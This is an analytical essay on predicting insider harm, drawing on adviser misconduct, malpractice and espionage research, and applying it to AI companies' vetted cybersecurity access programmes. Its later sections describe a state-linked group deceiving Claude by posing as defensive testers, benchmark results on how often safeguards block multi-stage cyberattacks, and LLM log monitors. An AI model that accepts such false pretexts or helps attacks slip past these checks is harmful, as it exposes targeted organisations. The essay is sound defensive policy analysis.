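A few professions keep records on all their members, so researchers can compare offenders with everyone else. In those comparisons, past misconduct is the best-supported predictor, followed by the conduct of the person's employer. The evidence is weakest for debts, divorces, grudges and personality, which fill most accounts of famous spies, because researchers have mainly looked for them in people they already knew to be guilty.

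### Past misconduct

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) followed about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted misconduct only when the public register showed an outcome against the adviser, such as a settled customer complaint, a regulator's final ruling or a criminal conviction. About 0.6% of advisers got such an entry in a given year, and about 7% had one at some point in their career.

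Advisers with an earlier misconduct entry were about five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new one. The gap remained when the researchers compared people at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so a lax employer or a local scandal can't explain it. Bad luck can't explain it either, because if misconduct were random, about 2% of the advisers with one entry would have had a second, but 27% did.

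The risk fades slowly. In the first year after an entry, 11% of advisers got another, compared with about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. The first-year figure may be too high, because one scandal can produce entries in two calendar years, but that can hardly explain why the risk was still 2.5 times the average after nine years.

Among doctors, past malpractice claims also predict future ones. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined 66,426 paid malpractice claims against 54,099 US doctors between 2005 and 2014. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one, and their chance of another within two years was 24%. Doctors with two paid claims had about double the risk of doctors with one, according to The Hospitalist.

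The study's best-known finding is that about 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims. Paid claims would be somewhat concentrated even if all doctors were equally likely to have one, because they are rare enough that most doctors had none in ten years, and chance alone would give a few doctors two. The 1% figure implies a total of roughly 870,000 doctors. If the same claims had been spread among them at random, about 2,400 doctors would have had two or more. About 8,700 actually did, which is between three and four times as many.

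Some of that clustering may reflect the risks of doctors' work rather than the quality of their care. In Boodman (2016), a commentator from Florida State University objects that some doctors accept riskier patients and attempt riskier procedures. Studdert conceded the point but thought it couldn't explain the whole pattern, and called substandard care "the obvious candidate" for the rest. The kind of work clearly matters, since neurosurgeons had four times the psychiatrists' risk of a repeat claim. Similarly, in security, a penetration tester who takes the most aggressive assignments will probably attract more complaints than a colleague who reviews code.

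Malpractice is also closer to negligence than to betrayal. The financial study is a better guide to deliberate harm, because Egan and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

### Higher risk is not the same as identification

A predictor indicates higher relative risk if people who have it offend more often than people who don't. It can identify individual offenders only if most people who have it offend and few others do. Past misconduct easily meets the first standard but not the second.

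Among 1,000 financial advisers, about 73 have a record of misconduct. These advisers commit new misconduct at five times the average rate, so in a given year two of them will do so and 71 will not. The other 927 have a much lower rate, but they will account for about four cases because there are so many of them.

| Among 1,000 advisers in one year | Number of advisers | New cases expected | Chance that one of them offends |
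|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier record | 73 | 2.2 | 3% |
| With a clean record | 927 | 3.8 | 0.4% |

A regulator who barred all 73 would prevent about 36% of that year's misconduct, or about 31% if advisers with clean records took over the work and offended at their usual rate. Most misconduct would continue because it comes from people with clean records.

The limit is even lower in the malpractice data. All 54,099 doctors had at least one paid claim during the ten years, about 8,700 had at least two, and only about 3,700 claims were a doctor's third or later. Barring every doctor after two paid claims would have prevented less than 6% of all paid claims. Barring them after one would have prevented 19%, but 84% of the doctors barred had no further paid claim in the period. The 6% and 19% figures would be somewhat higher if the rule also counted claims from before 2005.

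Prediction is even harder when the offence is rare. Of the 209 Americans in Herbig's espionage data, 191 were men, and men hold about four times as many of the government and military jobs that give access to secrets as women do. Per job, men were between two and three times as likely to spy, but suspecting every man would not identify the spies. At the middle estimate of the espionage rate, even a predictor that multiplied the risk by five would leave a clearance holder with only about a 1 in 300,000 chance of spying in a given year.

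A record of misconduct is a good reason to narrow someone's access or supervise them more closely, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that someone is safe. Nearly everyone who applies to a trusted access programme will probably have a clean record.

### The employer

Financial advisers whose firm's executives and officers had records of misconduct were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct themselves. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Wide differences between firms lasted for years and remained after the researchers accounted for each firm's type of business and regulator.

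Bad leaders may corrupt their staff, but people inclined to misconduct may also seek out firms that tolerate it. Egan and colleagues found good evidence that they do. Firms that hired more advisers with misconduct records were also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct, which makes those firms attractive to people who expect to offend again. The researchers also cite evidence that fraud spreads between firms through advisers' career networks, so influence probably plays some part.

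Leaders' records would help an AI company choose which organisations to trust under either explanation, so the company wouldn't need to settle which one is right. The cause matters more to a firm trying to improve. If executives influence how their staff behave, replacing those executives should help the existing staff behave better. If the firm tends to hire and keep people who behave badly, it also has to change whom it hires and keeps.

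Written rules are poor evidence of a healthy organisation. In CREST's *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a recorded discussion from a British security research centre, the organisational psychologist Rosalind Searle describes her studies in Italy and the UK. Workplaces with a code of conduct had more "moral disengagement", in which people persuade themselves that harmful conduct is acceptable. Searle thinks organisations treat the code as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Existing misconduct may also have led some organisations to write a code. Informal ways to raise concerns seemed to do more good than codes did.

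### What changes after someone is approved

Past conduct often gives no warning of betrayal, because few spies sought access in order to spy. One exception was Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student who offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985. He had no secrets yet, but planned to begin spying as soon as he received his top secret clearance.

Herbig's data are the fullest source on what happened to offenders before they turned. Besides motives, she recorded life events for the 209, mostly from press reports, court papers and books. In the six months before they began:

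- 68 (33%) reportedly had trouble with debt.
- 20 (10%) had marital problems, and the same number had begun an affair.
- 19 (9%) had separated or divorced.
- 7 (3%) had lost a relative or close friend.

An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the espionage for 16 of the offenders, and a conflict with someone or a dispute at work for another 16. Herbig describes a slow build-up followed by a trigger. For example, someone going through an expensive divorce may spend months resisting the idea of selling secrets, then give in when another lawyer's bill arrives.

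These percentages are probably too low, because journalists don't report every spy's debts. Even accurate percentages wouldn't show that debt predicts espionage, because Herbig didn't compare spies with clearance holders who stayed loyal. If a third of the loyal holders also had trouble with debt, debt would predict nothing. If only 5% did, debt would be a strong predictor in relative terms, but still useless for identifying individual spies.

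The typical offender has also changed. Money was the main or only motive for 63% of those who began in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began later. The share motivated by loyalty to another country or cause rose from 18% to about 35%. More than half of the 1980s group were under 30 when they began, compared with 16% of the later group. A profile based on the 1980s cases would have focused on young people short of money just as older people with divided loyalties were becoming more common.

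Personality is a similarly limited predictor. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, Wilder (2017) argues that espionage requires weaknesses of personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. The three interact, because reckless or self-important people tend to create crises and then handle them badly. Psychologists who study spies consistently find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. But Wilder acknowledges that many people, perhaps most, have some of these features and never do anything wrong. She thinks healthier traits, such as empathy or the habit of thinking about consequences, keep these features in check.

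A crisis may also be invisible to others. Bankruptcy and divorce leave records, but Wilder also counts silent, lasting rage over a perceived injustice as a crisis. Only 16 of Herbig's 209 offenders reportedly behaved very differently from normal before they began spying. Unexplained wealth was more common, at 21%, but it appeared after they had started, so it could only help catch people who were already spies.

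### The critical path

The psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers combined many of these factors in the critical-path model of insider risk. The path starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or reacting badly to stress. A stressful event follows, such as a death or a demotion, or even a marriage, a birth or a promotion. The person then begins to behave in worrying ways, such as quarrelling with colleagues or ignoring security rules. Finally, the organisation fails to notice, or responds so badly that the person feels more aggrieved.

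If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, his case fits this sequence well, because he had a psychiatric history and his vaccine programme was under threat. Earlier research summarised by Herbig also supports parts of the model. A 2006 comparison of spies with people who sabotaged their employers' computers found that most in both groups had troubling predispositions, and that stressful events usually made the offence more likely. In many cases the organisation had missed or ignored rule-breaking.

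But researchers built the model from known offenders, so it has the same weakness as Herbig's figures. A proper test would score people in trusted positions in advance, wait several years and compare the scores of those who caused harm with everyone else's. Espionage is so rare that the test would need an enormous group. Paul Martin, a former head of the UK authority that became NPSA, says in the CREST discussion that the evidence for threat indicators is often poor and has huge gaps.

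The model may be more useful for deciding how to respond. Unlike suspension, offering help to someone with debts or a failing marriage doesn't require an accurate prediction, because it does little harm if the person was never going to offend. Martin says that early intervention should often be a matter of welfare rather than discipline.

### Grievances and ignored warnings

Resentment towards an employer motivated 59 of Herbig's 209 offenders (28%), but it was the only motive for just 11. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, took early retirement in 1989 on terms he resented. He left with classified documents about Navy programmes and later tried to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. Brian Orr, who worked on the network that controls military satellites, retired after the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011. He sold data from the network for $5,000 to an agent he believed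 was working for China.

Feeling badly treated is common, though, and these figures also lack a comparison group. Offenders have a reason to exaggerate their grievances. Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and for some of them, their own account is the only evidence of motive. The timing of such offences is a little more informative. Research she summarises found that insiders who steal from or damage an organisation often do so as they leave, even when they leave voluntarily.

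Colleagues are well placed to notice a grievance, but many hesitate to report one. In a 1994 US opinion poll, half the respondents said they would immediately report a co-worker who broke security rules, and half said they would first advise the person to stop. In later focus groups, employees said they would report conduct that was serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping classified papers at home. They were less willing to report drinking, absences or marital trouble. So colleagues are least likely to report the early signs in the critical-path model, which appear while help might still prevent the offence.

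Sometimes an organisation receives a warning and changes nothing. Aaron Alexis, a defence contractor's employee, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. He had passed repeated background investigations, and in the month before the attack he had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health.

Colleagues can also increase the risk. Searle describes an employee who struggled to fit in at a technical organisation. Co-workers eased the tension by joking that the person was "007", which gave the employee a role in the group for the first time. Searle believes the joke unintentionally encouraged the behaviour that later made this person a serious insider threat. Managers changed over the period and missed what was happening. This is a single case, and nobody can know whether the person would have become a threat without the joke.

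### What an AI company could observe

An AI company has much less personal information about its users than an employer has about its staff, but a far more detailed record of how they use the dangerous capability.

| Predictor, with the best-supported first | What the company could observe | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past misconduct | Earlier violations on its own service; convictions in public records | Bans by other AI companies, quiet dismissals, undetected offences |
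| The employer's conduct | Public rulings against a client company or its executives | New firms without a history, and people who work alone |
| Debt, divorce or a dispute at work | A job change, if the employer reports it | Nearly everything else, unless the user mentions it |
| Personality | Hints in the way someone writes to the model | Whether healthier traits keep the weaknesses in check |

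Past misconduct, the strongest predictor, is harder to use in security than in finance. Egan and colleagues could study repeat offenders because US financial advisers must register and disclose complaints, rulings and dismissals. Independent security researchers generally need no licence, so an AI company has no comparable register. It could build a partial one by sharing confirmed violations with its competitors, but a mistaken entry could shut an honest researcher out of every programme.

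The company could learn about some personal crises, since people tell chatbots about their debts and the managers they hate. Using those conversations to judge risk would be unwise, even apart from privacy concerns. The evidence that such troubles predict harm is weak, and users who found out about the monitoring would stop mentioning their troubles or avoid asking for help.

The remaining option is to monitor usage logs, which can reveal changes that a background check could not, such as a vetted defender starting to probe unfamiliar companies at three in the morning or asking how to hide the source of an attack. But tests on artificial data suggest that AI models reading logs can raise many false alarms. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 found all four logs that described an insider threat, but also flagged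 39 of 381 harmless ones. In a second run with no insider threats, it flagged 45 of 385 logs.

Results depend heavily on the choice of model. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested several on a simulated company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same on their verdicts about the threats, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2% of innocent behaviour and Llama 81%. Newer models may do better. Both tests measured whether a model could recognise an insider threat already present in the records, which is easier than predicting one.

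Real logs from security work would also be harder to interpret than logs from an ordinary office, because attacking systems is part of the job. A tester who suddenly starts probing an unfamiliar network at night may have just won a new client or may have turned to crime. The company could ask testers to register each client in advance and confirm the job with that client. This would explain many innocent changes in behavior, but it wouldn't reveal a tester who does the agreed work and then sells what they find.

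## What vetting can detect, and what AI companies now check

AI companies have to decide whom to admit before they have any usage logs to review. They can verify an applicant's identity and occupation fairly reliably. Identifying the few applicants who will later cause harm is much harder, largely because when very few people in a group are dangerous, even a good test mostly flags harmless ones.

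### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom were spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It thought real polygraphs could not achieve that accuracy.

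Whoever runs the test has to choose how strong a response counts as failing. A "suspicious" threshold catches most spies, while a "friendly" one avoids accusing loyal employees.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

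At the suspicious threshold, the test wrongly flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. At the friendly threshold, it classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. That accuracy means little, because a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged people who are spies for any group. Call the base rate of spies *p*, the share of spies who fail the test *s*, and the share of loyal employees who fail it *f*. Then:

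share of flagged people who are spies = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

For the suspicious threshold, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8, and *f* is 1,598 ÷ 9,990, or 0.16. Correctly flagged spies are 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of all employees, and wrongly flagged loyal employees are 0.16 × 0.999 = 0.1598. Dividing 0.0008 by the total of 0.1606 shows that 0.5% of flagged employees are spies.

If only one employee in 100,000 is a spy, the correctly flagged share of employees falls to 0.000008, but the wrongly flagged share stays at about 0.16 because nearly everyone was already loyal. Only one in 20,000 people flagged at the suspicious threshold is then a spy, or about one in 2,000 at the friendly threshold. An agency with 10,000 employees would probably have no spies, yet the suspicious threshold would still flag about 1,600 people.

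The same test gives fewer false alarms per guilty person when guilt is common. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, 83% of those who fail at the suspicious threshold are guilty. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

Rates in other professions suggest that the base rate of harmful users in trusted access programmes is closer to that of the spies than to that of the suspects. About one police officer in 1,000 is arrested each year, which matches the rate in the council's example. If the rate were instead that of Texas handgun licence holders, 18 convictions per 100,000, only about one in 1,100 people flagged would be a future offender.

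At the suspicious threshold, an employee who fails the test is five times as likely to be a spy as the average employee, but a failed test is not enough to identify a spy.

The council's arithmetic applies to any check of similar accuracy, including an interview or a personality questionnaire. Real checks may well be less accurate. In all 57 studies of polygraph accuracy that the council drew on, examiners asked about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening job applicants is harder because it means predicting one kind of behaviour from another, such as future spying from past drug use.

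Doctors who screen for rare diseases can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council knew of no such test for spies, so it advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for dismissal. It thought polygraphs might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe they work. But it worried that officials would also trust polygraphs and relax other precautions.

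### Identity, purpose and future conduct

Vetting can try to establish a person's identity, professional purpose or future conduct. Identity is the easiest because someone else already has a record of it, such as the office that issued the person's passport. If an honest applicant's photo is blurred, the company can ask for another one, a kind of follow-up test that the polygraph lacks.

A professional purpose takes more work to check, but much of the evidence is public. Accreditation bodies list the firms they have approved, and a client can confirm that it hired a tester. Such evidence shows that someone does security work, but not that a particular request is part of it. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Unlike the user's identity, the target and the authorisation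 can change with every job.

A company can only infer future conduct from past conduct, using predictors that fail to identify most offenders.

Even identity checks sometimes go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It has not published how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should have failed. A company can at least correct this kind of fault by running the check again.

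### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, as the company explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). People who need more access can apply to the company's verification programme, which has had three tiers since October. All three include Anthropic's strongest models but differ in how much cybersecurity work the safeguards allow. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

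| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
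| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must describe their security work and show a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login at this tier and stop accepting long-lived keys.

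Red Team Access requires much more evidence of professional purpose. A red team attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications, and show recent work for a client.

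A company's own red team must name its leader and prove that the company has a working security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

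Most of this evidence is hard to invent on short notice. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Anthropic relies much more on the employer's word for background checks. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they run these checks, but the published rules don't specify what a check should cover. One employer might search criminal records in every country where someone has lived, while another might phone two former managers. The employer wants access, so it has little reason to check more thoroughly than the rules require. But the employer has met the people it is vouching for, and Anthropic usually hasn't.

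The seat limits reduce how many people each employer has to vouch for. In the upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is within the limit again. The limits apply to each organisation, so they don't cap the size of the whole programme.

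Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can use the programme for internal work without retention. If an incident occurred at one of them, Anthropic would presumably have less data to examine.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the programme on clients' systems needs separate approval, and the clients usually receive finished work without ever prompting the model themselves. These rules prevent a firm from quietly passing its access on to hundreds of customers, but they don't protect those customers from the firm's own staff. Angelo Martino, the ransomware negotiator, harmed clients of the firm he worked for.

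### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, a wider security project that began in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The access programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and writing attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception.

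OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key, so someone who steals only the password can't use the account. It also considers risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. For Red, it requires "stronger verification" but gives far less detail than Anthropic about what counts as proof. A detailed list helps both honest applicants and impostors prepare.

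The companies also limit their lower tiers in different ways. Anthropic gives Defense Access users its strongest models but still blocks most attacks. OpenAI doesn't relax the safeguards on its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users, and reduces refusals only on certain other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. An impostor in Blue would therefore get more freedom with a weaker model. Comparing the risks would require running the same attacks in both tiers, but only Anthropic has published results.

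In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says that it does not expect its identity and use-case requirements to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside other safeguards.

### Fifty simulated attacks

Anthropic tested those other safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks with the safeguards for each access level, and The Hacker News reports the results.

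| Safeguards | Tasks blocked, out of 50 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50, all on the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | Not reported |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Defense Access users can do much more than the public, but the safeguards still stop most full attacks. In testing, 4 of 50 attempts got through. Because the test was small, that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Todd calls the attempts "trials", so some may have repeated the same scenario, which would make the uncertainty larger. A patient attacker could also try again with different wording.

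At the Red Team tier, the safeguards made no measurable difference, so someone with that access who decided to attack a real company would have had the same success rate on this benchmark as someone using the model without safeguards. Todd reports that Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems, but evidently none of the 50 tasks triggered those blocks.

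The model's own refusals are a weak second line of defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards the company applies in ordinary use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring to guard against misuse at the Red Team tier, and monitoring is harder there. When the safeguards block a Defense Access user's attack, Anthropic also learns that something may be wrong. A Red Team user's attack would trigger no such warning, and it would look much like the user's authorised work in the logs.

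Anthropic cited the results as grounds for confidence that it could safely offer advanced capabilities to more defenders. They are good evidence that the Defense Access safeguards stop most attacks. For Red Team Access, they show that the safeguards don't obstruct testers, which was the purpose of the tier, but they can't show that Anthropic has admitted the right testers. The National Research Council's warning about overconfidence applies because Anthropic relies on vetting when it removes the blocks.

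### Pretending to be a defender

The simplest way to misuse a dual-use capability is to falsely claim to be a defender. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign and had told the model that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Claude could not verify the group's identity or check with a client, so it could judge only whether the story sounded plausible.

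Trusted access programmes are a sensible response because they move that judgement out of the conversation. An applicant has to make the claim to the company in advance, with evidence, which makes lying much harder than it is in a chat window. This should discourage most petty criminals.

A well-funded state has more options. It could set up or buy a real security company, or recruit someone who already works at one. It could also borrow an identity, as the North Korean job seekers did from a cleared American. In each case the documents would be genuine, so checking them more carefully would not reveal the deception. Anthropic prohibits requests with "stated malicious intent" at every tier, but a capable impostor would conceal that intent.

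Still, impostors are probably easier to catch than future traitors, partly because the programmes attract them, so they may be fairly common among applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and that the checks reject 90% of impostors and 5% of honest applicants. The company would reject 90 impostors and 495 honest people, so about one rejected applicant in six or seven would be an impostor, compared with one spy in every 200 employees who failed the polygraph at the suspicious threshold.

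Ten impostors would still get in, and the others could try again, since Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This is reasonable for someone who sent the wrong certificate, but it is safe only if Anthropic links repeated attempts by the same people, including attempts under new names.

### Turning away honest people

The 495 honest applicants in that example would also be worse off, and so would anyone whose software they might have protected. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes what it is like to need access. Van de Meer is a German security researcher who warns strangers when, for instance, their security cameras are open to the internet. In September, before the three tiers existed, Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of one of his sessions and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. He hadn't been planning anything offensive. The same thing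 had happened several times while he was tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system.

Something he didn't type may have triggered the safeguards, because they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Even a harmless question can trigger them if it is about a suspicious file. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms.

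Van de Meer supported the restriction and applied to the programme. He showed photo ID, filled in a form about his work, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. A researcher who has done equally good work privately would have much less evidence to offer.

Some honest people can't qualify. A freelance penetration tester who applies as an individual can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if their whole job is attacking clients' systems with permission. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or say which check the applicant failed. Keeping the reason secret makes it harder for impostors to learn from their mistakes, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting theirs.

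Developers who are rejected can usually still review and patch their own code with the public models. Rejection is a greater loss for someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a sceptical software maker will fix it.

Both companies reduce this downside by offering partial access. Anthropic gives applicants for the upper tiers Defense Access, if they qualify for it, while it reviews the rest of their application. Partial access is a better response to an uncertain result than rejection, for much the same reason that the National Research Council wanted a failed polygraph to lead to an investigation instead of a dismissal.

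### Which predictors the checks cover

Most of the detailed requirements concern identity, professional purpose and account security. They are well suited to stopping impostors and thieves but are much less related to the known predictors of betrayal.

| Predictor of harm | What the programmes check on admission | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Past misconduct | Anthropic's upper tiers require employers to attest to background checks; OpenAI considers unspecified "risk considerations" | A published standard for those checks, any stated criminal record check for individuals in Defense Access, and a shared record of bans by other AI companies |
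| The employer's conduct | Anthropic asks red teams and testing firms for security certificates, accreditations or evidence of past work | The disciplinary and legal record of the firm's executives |
| Debt, divorce or a grievance | Nothing | Nearly everything, although the evidence that these predict harm is weak |
| Personality | Nothing | Little worth adding, since many harmless people have the same traits |

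Leaving out questions about debts and marriages is sensible. Asking 10,000 security researchers about them would repeat the polygraph's problem, putting hundreds of harmless people under suspicion for each one who might someday cause harm. It would also drive good applicants away.

A better check for past misconduct would have a limited benefit. Among financial advisers, barring everyone with a misconduct record would prevent about a third of new misconduct. Security professionals also hold their clients' trust and can profit from betraying it, so that figure is a reasonable guide to the most such a check might achieve in security. The benefit would probably be smaller, because security has no public register of complaints and dismissals.

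The most useful missing check is on the record of a firm's leaders, which helps predict how their staff will behave. An AI company could search court judgments and regulators' rulings without questioning employees. A security certificate is a poor substitute, since a firm with dishonest managers can also protect its systems well.

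## When the trusted holder is a government, an army or a company

Anthropic's two upper tiers are open only to organisations, and governments are likely to want the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. An organisation's or government's leaders and aims can change after approval.

NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments, dropped some customers after finding new political, legal or human rights risks, according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023). Those customers already had valid export licences.

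An organisation can also make harm its policy. A police officer who spies on a former partner is breaking the rules, and colleagues can report it. If a minister orders the same officer to spy on a newspaper editor, the spying becomes part of the job, and the officer may commit an offence by refusing. Even senior officers face this problem. *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion when a senior US commander resists an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in a way that might violate civil liberties at home. Monitoring for employees who break rules would miss this harm because everyone involved is following the rules.

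Punishment is harder too. When Angelo Martino betrayed his clients, federal investigators caught him and a judge sent him to prison. But a government that misuses a capability may control the police, the prosecutors and the records that an investigation would need.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The usual conclusion is that a ruler with a more dangerous enemy needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that this overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power then has to defeat the same enemy.

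In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *s*, which combines the general's skill with the army's resources. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and the enemy has strength *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. The general gets a benefit *b* from life under the present ruler, where 1 is the value of ruling in person, and a coup costs him *c*. If he loses any fight, his benefit is zero. His expected payoffs are:

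loyalty = *b* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *T*)

coup = [*s* ÷ (*s* + 1)] × [*s* ÷ (*s* + *T*)] − *c*

A loyal general has to beat only the enemy, while a plotter has to beat the ruler's guards and then the enemy. Rearranging the two payoffs shows that a coup is worthwhile only if the enemy is weaker than this threshold:

*T*\* = (*s* ÷ *c*) × [*s* ÷ (*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use a benefit of 0.25 and a coup cost of 0.30. With those values, an army of strength 3 gives the general these payoffs:

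| Enemy's strength | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | Stages a coup |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Stays loyal, but only just |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Stays loyal |

Surprisingly, a serious threat makes the general loyal. A stronger enemy makes power less valuable, since the general may soon lose it, but power remains just as hard to seize.

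A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can therefore always avoid a coup. Against an enemy of strength 4, the army that offers the best protection for its cost also has strength 4, and the ruler can build it safely. Against an enemy of strength 1, the best army for its cost would have strength 3 but would revolt, so the ruler has to stop at about 2.2.

The danger returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler expects an enemy of strength 4 and builds an army to match, but the general knows the enemy's strength is only 1. He has far more force than he needs to survive, so he takes power. A cautious ruler could build an army of strength 2.2, which would stay loyal in either case. But if the enemy turned out to be strong, that army would have only a 35% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the larger one.

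Some evidence supports the model. McMahon and Slantchev cite research finding that coups are less common during wars and international crises, though they acknowledge other explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot. They also mention Mali, where soldiers overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. They use the case to show that a threat outlasts a coup, but it also shows that a serious threat doesn't guarantee loyalty.

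This source of loyalty depends on the guardian also facing the enemy. A government that turns its hacking tools on its own citizens must still defend itself against hostile states. A security company that sells its clients' secrets may face no such danger, because the attackers are targeting its clients.

The information problem applies more directly to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI know much more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do, and most outsiders couldn't judge how urgent the December cryptography findings were. People who overestimate a threat may give their protectors more power than the threat requires.

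### American training and later coups

The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, partly to teach respect for human rights and civilian control. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) examined 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that coups were more likely where the US had trained more officers. *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (Savage) estimates that the average country's yearly risk doubles from 1% to 2%. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one coup would rise from about 10% to 18%.

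Savage and Caverley think training makes an army more powerful relative to its government. Weapons or money from an ally can free up funds for a ruler to spend on loyal guards and informers. But when an ally trains officers, the ruler can't transfer their skills to anyone else.

According to The Journalist's Resource, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who ousted Egypt's elected government in 2013, had spent a year at the US Army War College and written a thesis there on democracy. But individual cases like this don't show that foreign training causes coups, because ambitious officers may be more likely both to win places on foreign courses and to lead coups.

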